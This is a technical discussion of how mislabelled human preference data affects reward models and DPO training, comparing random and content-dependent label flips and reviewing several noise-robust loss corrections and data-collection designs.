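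The judge in this test is a weaker standard than the word "clean" suggests, because it learned from the original labels and so shares any biases of the people who made them. If the crowdworkers favoured confident answers regardless of accuracy, the judge would also favour confident picks. When no labels were swapped, the picking model and the judge had learned from the same data, so a gain was almost guaranteed.

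The original labels also contain errors. Wu estimates that 10–15% of them are wrong. The 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers suggests about 25%, if both groups share the same preferences and make mistakes equally often. If 25% are wrong, swapping 16.3% of the labels at random would leave about 33% wrong, because some swaps correct existing mistakes. The 16.3% therefore doesn't show how many errors a dataset can contain before its margin halves.

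### Close pairs and clear pairs

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels selectively, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping labels on the largest-margin pairs left the reward signal mostly intact, while swapping them on the smallest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. The smaller model changed its preferred answer on 23% of the test pairs after the largest-margin swaps, 40% after the smallest-margin swaps, and 20% after random swaps at the same rate.

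The choice model predicts the opposite, that reversing labels should do much more damage on clear pairs than on close ones. An answer that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time, and reversing every label lowers that to 45%. For an answer that leads by 3, the same reversal lowers the win rate from 95% to 5%.

The paper doesn't state how it computed the margins used to sort the pairs, so it is hard to know what the two groups had in common. Wu suggests that people are also most likely to miss a swapped answer on ambiguous pairs, but the evidence comes from AI judges, not from the human experiment. The selective runs show that two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can produce very different reward models, but they don't show which pairs most need protection from wrong labels.

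### Errors that change the direction of the reward

An example shows the difference between random errors and errors linked to content. Suppose raters care only about accuracy and choose the more accurate answer 80% of the time. The more accurate answer is the longer one in half the pairs and the shorter one in the other half. A reward model trained on these labels learns one weight for accuracy and one for length.

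| Labels | More accurate answer wins when longer | More accurate answer wins when shorter | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 20% flipped at random | 68% | 68% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 20% flipped, all where the more accurate answer is shorter | 80% | 56% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

The reward models in the last two rows were trained with the same number of flipped labels and give accuracy a similar weight. With random flips, the model still ranks answers by accuracy alone, but with the other flips it also rewards length, which none of the raters cared about. It would give a higher score to an answer that is one unit less accurate but two units longer, and a language model trained with it would learn to write longer answers.

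Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe when random flips shrink the scores without changing their direction. They consider a reward that is a weighted sum of features and set out three conditions:

- The chance of a flip doesn't depend on the features of the answers.
- That chance is below 50%.
- The differences between answers are spread evenly in all directions of the feature space.

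With enough data, ordinary training then finds weights that are in the right proportions but smaller. Flips that depend on features can distort those proportions even when they affect a minority of labels. In the extreme case, if every label is reversed on pairs where the more accurate response is the shorter one, the labels match those of people who care only about length.

In simulations, Luo and colleagues made label flips more likely along a feature unrelated to the true preference, then measured the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. When the features had a skewed distribution, the angle was 9 degrees with correct labels, 16 with 10% of the labels flipped, 37 with 30% and 58 with 40%. When the features had a bell-shaped distribution, similar flips left the direction of the learned weights intact, so the harm depends on the features of the answers being compared as well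 as on the label errors.

Neural networks may not satisfy the conditions exactly. In Wu's smaller reward model, the correlation between an answer's score and its length rose from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% random swaps, although the swaps favoured neither long nor short answers. This may be because length is easy for a model to learn, so it still affects the score when noise hides subtler qualities.

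Whether errors depend on the content of the answers matters more to a collector than the overall error rate. Lapses are unrelated to content if the rater guesses evenly between the two answers, and a position offset is unrelated to content if the order of the answers is random. But if the newer model's answer always appears on the left, an offset toward the left becomes a preference for whatever distinguishes that model's writing. Randomising the order turns this harmful error into one that mainly increases the amount of data needed. It doesn't correct a habit of choosing the longer answer, because that answer is longer in either position.

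### Correcting for a known flip rate

Most corrections for noisy labels modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs and uses the increase in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as its score. Let g be the lead of the answer recorded as chosen, L(g) = −log σ(g) the usual loss, and ε the share of flipped labels. Two corrections are

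smoothed loss = (1 − ε) · L(g) + ε · L(−g)

robust loss = [(1 − ε) · L(g) − ε · L(−g)] / (1 − 2ε)

The first is label smoothing, also called conservative DPO. The second comes from *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024). The two differ only in a minus sign and the division, but they have opposite effects.

Suppose ε is 10% and the better answer leads by 2. The usual loss is 0.127 if the label is right and 2.127 if it is flipped. The robust loss for a correct label is

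(0.9 × 0.127 − 0.1 × 2.127) / 0.8 = −0.123

and for a flipped label it is

(0.9 × 2.127 − 0.1 × 0.127) / 0.8 = 2.377

The losses for nine correct labels and one flipped label average 0.127, exactly the usual loss for a correct label, so the effect of the flips cancels out on average.

Label smoothing doesn't recover the original preference. If raters choose an answer 90% of the time and 10% of the labels are then flipped, that answer is the recorded winner in 82% of comparisons. Ordinary training then produces a score gap of 1.52 between the two answers, smoothing produces 1.13, and the robust loss produces 2.20, the true value. Smoothing does stop a model from becoming too sure of any single label, since with ε at 10% its loss is lowest when the recorded answer leads by 2.2.

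The robust loss has no such stopping point. It keeps falling as the lead grows, and the pull towards a larger lead never drops below ε / (1 − 2ε), or 0.125 in this example. Contradictory labels on similar pairs normally balance this pull, but they might not do so for a language model that can memorise each pair separately.

In psychophysical terms, both methods assume that every rater has the same lapse rate on every pair, and ε is half that rate. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory also assumes that ε is known, although in practice they choose it by testing several values on held-out data. They prove that random flips multiply the bound on the estimation error by 1 / (1 − 2ε). If 10% of labels are flipped, making up for the flips takes about 1.6 times as much data, in line with the loss of information above. When they added flips to a film-review task and to Anthropic's data, the robust loss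 outperformed both ordinary DPO and smoothing.

This kind of correction cannot fix learned weights that point in the wrong direction, because it corrects every label in the same way. In Luo and colleagues' simulations with skewed features, the robust loss brought the learned weights at most half a degree closer to the true weights than ordinary training did.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

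Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. If p is the model's probability for the recorded choice, their loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

Christiano and colleagues used this form with a fixed lapse rate ε, but here a second, small model predicts ε for each pair from the answers' length, their implicit scores, and how improbable their wording is under the language model. This assumes that the lapse rate depends on the stimulus, for instance because long answers are tiring to compare.

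Xu and colleagues flipped some of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels are based on AI ratings, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on it. The table shows how often the trained models scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one on unaltered test pairs.

| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 68% | 62% | 59% | 55% | 52% |
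| Label smoothing | 67% | 63% | 59% | 57% | 54% |
| Robust DPO | 70% | 66% | 62% | 57% | 48% |
| Flip rate predicted for each pair | 73% | 67% | 70% | 71% | 71% |

The flips barely hurt the new method, but the test favoured it because the added flips came from a formula of the same type as the one the method fits. The formula used random weights on the same kinds of features and reversed every pair whose predicted flip rate was at least 80%. Human mistakes are unlikely to follow such a sharp rule. When no flips were added, leaving only the errors already in the dataset, the method's accuracy was still 5 points higher than ordinary DPO's, but its win rate with an AI judge was no better (66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO).

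The features also can't represent the length habit in the example above. They include the two answers' average length and how much their lengths differ, but not which answer is longer. The method can therefore learn that raters make more mistakes when the lengths differ greatly, but not that the mistakes favour the longer answer.

Accuracy was again a poor guide to the quality of the trained model. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's accuracy by 16 points but its win rate by only 3. On a version of Anthropic's data with larger differences between chosen and rejected answers, flipping 10% lowered accuracy from 99% to 94% but the win rate from 87% to 34%.

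### Letting the model question each label

Two newer methods use the model's own disagreement with a label as evidence that the label is wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats every label as a mixture of correct, reversed and tied. The more strongly the model contradicts a label, the more weight the loss puts on the reversed label, and the loss treats pairs with an average lead partly as ties. This assumes that raters sometimes misreport a preference and sometimes have none, much like a forced choice with a hidden tie zone.

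Luo and colleagues give each label a reliability between 0 and 1, where 1 means the label can be trusted, ½ means it is uninformative, and 0 means it is reversed. A penalty keeps the reliability at exactly 1 unless the model clearly disagrees with the label. The method assumes that most labels are right and that mistakes stand out, which is plausible for misclicks on easy pairs.

Each method was used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with some labels randomly flipped. A separate reward model compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were judged equally good.

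| Labels flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability for each label | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing did worse than no correction, as the arithmetic above suggests, although in Xu and colleagues' experiments it often had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO. The last two methods seem immune to flips, but perhaps not because they find the wrong labels. Luo and colleagues found that when 10%, 20% and 30% of pairs were flipped, those pairs received exactly 10%, 20% and 30% of PLC-DPO's corrections. PLC-DPO was therefore spreading its corrections evenly across flipped and unflipped pairs, yet it won as often as the more selective method. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when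 no labels had been flipped, so much of their benefit may come from a gentler loss rather than better labels.

Immunity to flipped labels also depended on the length of training. It appeared after two passes through the data, but after one pass, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 44.8% with 10% of labels flipped to 32.6% with 30% flipped, and the other method declined similarly.

Cho and colleagues did not flip any labels themselves in their main experiments. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, PLC-DPO won 60.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on average, and the next best method won 55.5%. They also report that their method can tell reversed labels from ties, partly on the basis of human disagreement. But we can't tell from an improvement on unaltered data which labels, if any, the method corrected.

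Having only one label per pair limits any method of this kind. Luo and colleagues show that when flips are as likely as correct labels, even an algorithm that knows the true score gap must misjudge whether a label is flipped with probability 1 / (1 + e^|gap|). That is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3.

A more serious danger is that the model itself may be wrong. If it has learned to favour long answers, its predictions will contradict the choices of careful raters who preferred short ones, and the correction will weaken or reverse their labels. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method stays near the wrong direction if it starts there. In their simulations with skewed features, it brought the learned weights less than three degrees closer to the true ones than ordinary training did, and no closer when 40% of the labels were flipped.

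A record of who made each choice offers an independent check on the labels. Hosseini and colleagues' method uses this record to estimate each rater's sensitivity, and it doesn't need repeated judgments of the same pairs. On four control tasks with unreliable raters, it produced good behaviour where training that weighted all raters equally failed. Both the tasks and the raters were simulated.

### Improving the questions instead of the loss

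In all these experiments, the researchers changed the labels or the loss but not how the choices were collected. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model gets better when collectors randomise the order of answers, screen raters with easy pairs or shorten sessions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' delivery-game study comes closer to testing this. As described earlier, choices that followed the intended rule more closely didn't always give better training data in that study.

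A direct test would randomly assign raters to an ordinary or improved procedure, with the same budget for each, and train a separate model on each set of choices. Other people would then compare the models' answers, with each pair shown in both orders. An existing reward model would be poorly suited to this comparison because it may have the same biases that the improved procedure is meant to remove.

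The effect could be small. In Luo and colleagues' runs, randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered ordinary DPO's win rate by about 4 points. Detecting a difference that large takes about 1,200 independent judgments, and detecting one half as large takes about 4,900. Win rates also varied by a point or two between training runs with the same settings, so each procedure would need several runs.

Cost also matters, because money saved by using the ordinary procedure can buy more labels. If better collection halves the random flip rate from 10% to 5%, each label on a close pair becomes 27% more informative, so the improvement is worth paying for if it raises the price of a label by less than 27%. It is worth more than that if it also removes a habit such as choosing the longer answer, because extra labels that reflect the same habit would not correct the reward.
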